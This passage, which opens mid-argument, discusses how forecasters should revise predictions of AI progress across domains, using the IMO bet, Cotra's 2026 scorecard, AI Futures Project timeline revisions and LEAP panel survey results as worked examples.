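The forecast for mathematics is the same in both columns, so the forecaster needs results from several domains to tell which column is right. The choice matters a great deal for coding, where over two years a horizon grows 16-fold at the old rate, 23-fold at 2.25 doublings a year and 64-fold at 3 doublings a year.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has enough pairs of forecast errors to estimate the variances well.

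A result of 3.5 would be at about the 89th percentile of the original forecast, so it isn't a surprise by the 95th-percentile convention. The formula doesn't need a cutoff, and small errors justify small revisions. Very large errors need more care, because they may mean that the test is broken or that the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution is wrong.

Several surprises together are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose causes are mostly separate across domains, as in the first column, but five domains all show 3.5 doublings a year. Domain-specific effects and noise partly cancel out in the average, so the forecast for a sixth domain rises to 2.75 doublings a year, compared with 2.25 after a single surprise.

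Shared causes can also affect some domains more than others. If driving responds only a quarter as strongly as coding, its forecast should rise by 0.25 doublings a year, compared with 1 for coding, even if the causes are mostly shared. Faster AI research might improve a driverless car's software without speeding up permits or vehicle production.

In the model, a surprise means that growth rates have changed. If the surprise was instead a one-off jump in level, the forecaster can apply the same fractions to the jump and leave the growth rates unchanged.

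### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will advance, debated whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

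In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano also wrote that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The first revision doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as about twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not.

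He also said a loss would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. It wouldn't test trend extrapolation either, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. A bronze or silver medal wouldn't change his expectations, because he already thought those much more likely.

Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but neither solved problem 6, usually the hardest. Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet against gold. The experts in the 2022 tournament had been about as doubtful of gold as he was, and the superforecasters had been more doubtful. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which did not happen at the 2025 contest. He had said beforehand that gold without the hardest problem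 would change his views somewhat less than a solution to that problem would.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. By Bayes' rule, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If AI had failed, that person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (92% divided by 84%). Commenters thought the 2 to 1 update was too large, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much. He also wanted a larger set of bets.

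After the result, one commenter argued that it could have been predicted from METR's time horizons. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. The commenter added six months for the lag between development and release, and assumed that horizons in mathematics doubled every three months. Nine months therefore allowed three doublings, to 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes contestants have per problem.

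The conclusion depends on those assumptions. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon is about 95 minutes, which is barely enough. With METR's original seven months it is 49 minutes, and without the assumed release delay it is 40. All these figures also start from a horizon for software tasks. Another commenter started from an AI score on a different mathematics contest that spring and found that gold should have taken several more months.

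The person who made the claim said he had also predicted the result in advance. A new forecast would be a better test, and when a critic asked for one, he projected that the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, would exceed 80% by the end of 2025. The best score rose from about 45% to 72.6%, so the method's forecast was useful but somewhat too high.

### Cotra's 2026 scorecard

Cotra's forecasts in January 2026 covered several domains, which makes them a better test of how surprises spread. Besides forecasting the time horizon, she listed ten tasks in five categories on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each category she gave one task about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year and a harder one about 20%. She assessed them on 13 August.

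| Category | Task with about an 80% chance | Task with about a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not achieved |
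| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO: achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

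That estimate depends on the doubtful cases. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes arrived at an even pace. Two successes were clear. Counting the visual novel makes three, which is on schedule, and counting the journal paper too makes four, about a third more than expected. Agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but readers doubted that the agents could write up the work well enough to publish. Cotra thought AI had beaten the forecast in spirit, since she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

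Cotra's scorecard is evidence against raising every forecast after a surprise in one domain. Someone who saw the mathematical results and then expected AI to plan weddings would have been wrong, at least as of August. Cotra thinks a large real-world project like this exposes AI agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement. The causes of progress in mathematics apparently helped little or not at all with logistics.

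She had also estimated the odds of larger changes by the end of the year, including near-complete automation of AI research (10%) and AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field (5%). She did not think the early milestones justified raising these odds mechanically. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Fast progress on them is therefore weaker evidence about work with vague goals, such as deciding which research to pursue. People whose judgement she respects had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI.

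A surprise can also affect a forecast without changing the number. In February, Cotra kept her 10% forecast for automated research after the surprising result for Opus 4.6. Other forecasters had by then told her that 10% seemed high, and she might have lowered it if the new evidence hadn't made it feel right again.

### Revisions by the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions through the year, so readers can see which evidence led it to change its forecast dates. The April and November forecasts concern different milestones. An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI system that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

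| Forecast made in | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons for the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Part of this revision reflects a change in how progress is measured, because the trend is steeper on METR's new set of tasks. The rest came from new models that stayed on the faster trend and from further analysis of older results.

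Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he assumed an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a rough calculation that starts from 1.5 hours and counts 2,000 working hours in a year, three years of work is 12 doublings away. Those doublings would take about 66 months at 5.5 months each, or about 48 months at 4 months each. Lowering the target to one year reduces the 48 months to about 42. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the 24-month reduction. Their actual model gives earlier dates because it also allows growth to speed up.

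A shift of a few months in one person's median forecast may reflect how carefully they thought about it that day. In the discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), another forecaster gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, then looked more closely and decided that this didn't match his views, which he described as not very stable.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they added two ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI revenue. Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for full automation, and they wanted their forecast to depend less on that guess.

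METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much larger change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All the contributors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

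They checked this conclusion with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because in the remaining histories the speedup grew less steeply than in the typical history.

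Selecting histories in this way assumes that the speedup was about 1.7, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a large speedup has a 4% chance of being real, and that an investigation would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After such a report, the chance that it is real rises to 25%, a large revision that still leaves considerable doubt. These error rates are invented, and a forecaster who had already seen other signs of acceleration would have started well above 4%. The group is also unsure why its model failed, so the histories it kept may share the same fault.

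In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but criticises their timing. Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz writes that many of the updates look like people correcting an earlier failure to update. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

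The LEAP panel changed its forecasts much less, though it answered a different question. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Group | Mean in 2025 | Mean in 2026 | Change |
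|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Another 15% raised their answers by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. The average change was small, but it includes large moves in both directions. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and ended close to them.

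This was the first question the panel had answered twice. The median expert's date of 2050 for AGI comes from the 2026 survey alone, so we can't tell whether panelists changed their AGI dates. The small change also doesn't show that the panel ignored the evidence, because a faster year for benchmarks might reasonably have only a small effect on expectations for society in 2040, and the survey closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

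### Errors in both directions

A forecaster can revise too little by treating each domain as isolated. In the invented example with mostly shared causes, someone who saw the surprise in mathematics but kept the coding forecast at 2 doublings a year would expect a 16-fold increase over two years, while the better estimate is 64-fold. This mistake matters most when several domains exceed their forecasts together. A specialist who follows only one of them may keep attributing each result to causes specific to that domain.

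Applying one domain's result to every other domain can be just as serious a mistake. If progress in mathematics and coding has mostly separate causes, the coding forecast should rise only to 2.25 doublings a year. Assuming that coding will match the 3.5 doublings a year seen in mathematics would predict a 128-fold increase over two years, which is almost six times too high.

Forecasters may also notice only the surprises that point upward. Companies announce new records, but not that AI still failed at a task such as planning a wedding. Cotra had written that task down in January, so she had to check it. She had also scored her 2025 forecasts and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. Someone who remembered only the revenue figure would have concluded that everything about AI was moving faster than expected.

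A forecaster who would raise a probability if AI succeeds at a task has to lower it if AI fails. Christiano, for example, gave AI an 8% chance of gold and planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% if AI won it. To be consistent, he would have had to lower that probability to about 23.7% after four years without gold. The reduction is small because he expected AI to fail, but several such reductions would add up. A forecaster who skips them and still raises the probability after each success will drift upward over time.

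Changing a question after people have made their forecasts can hide an error or create one. Christiano and Yudkowsky both mentioned "the end of 2025" early in their debate, but Christiano later specified an AI built before the International Math Olympiad. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about their bet, he asked for the market to be decided by the stricter wording. If a system had first become capable of gold in November 2025, Yudkowsky would have been right under the looser wording and wrong under the stricter one.

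Dates for AGI have a similar problem. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its contributors' median forecast. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, Lifland explains that the scenario was faster than their medians and close to most of their modes, or single most likely dates. Someone who compares the title's 2027 with a later median of 2030 will think the forecast was revised, even if no contributor changed their mind.

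Changing a question is sometimes right. Kokotajlo had a reason to lower the horizon he required for an automated coder, and Cotra had a reason to separate solving a mathematical problem from writing a good paper about it. A forecaster can then score the old question as written and start a new one alongside it. Cotra's journal-paper forecast would stay open until December, alongside a new forecast of how many open problems AI will have solved by then.
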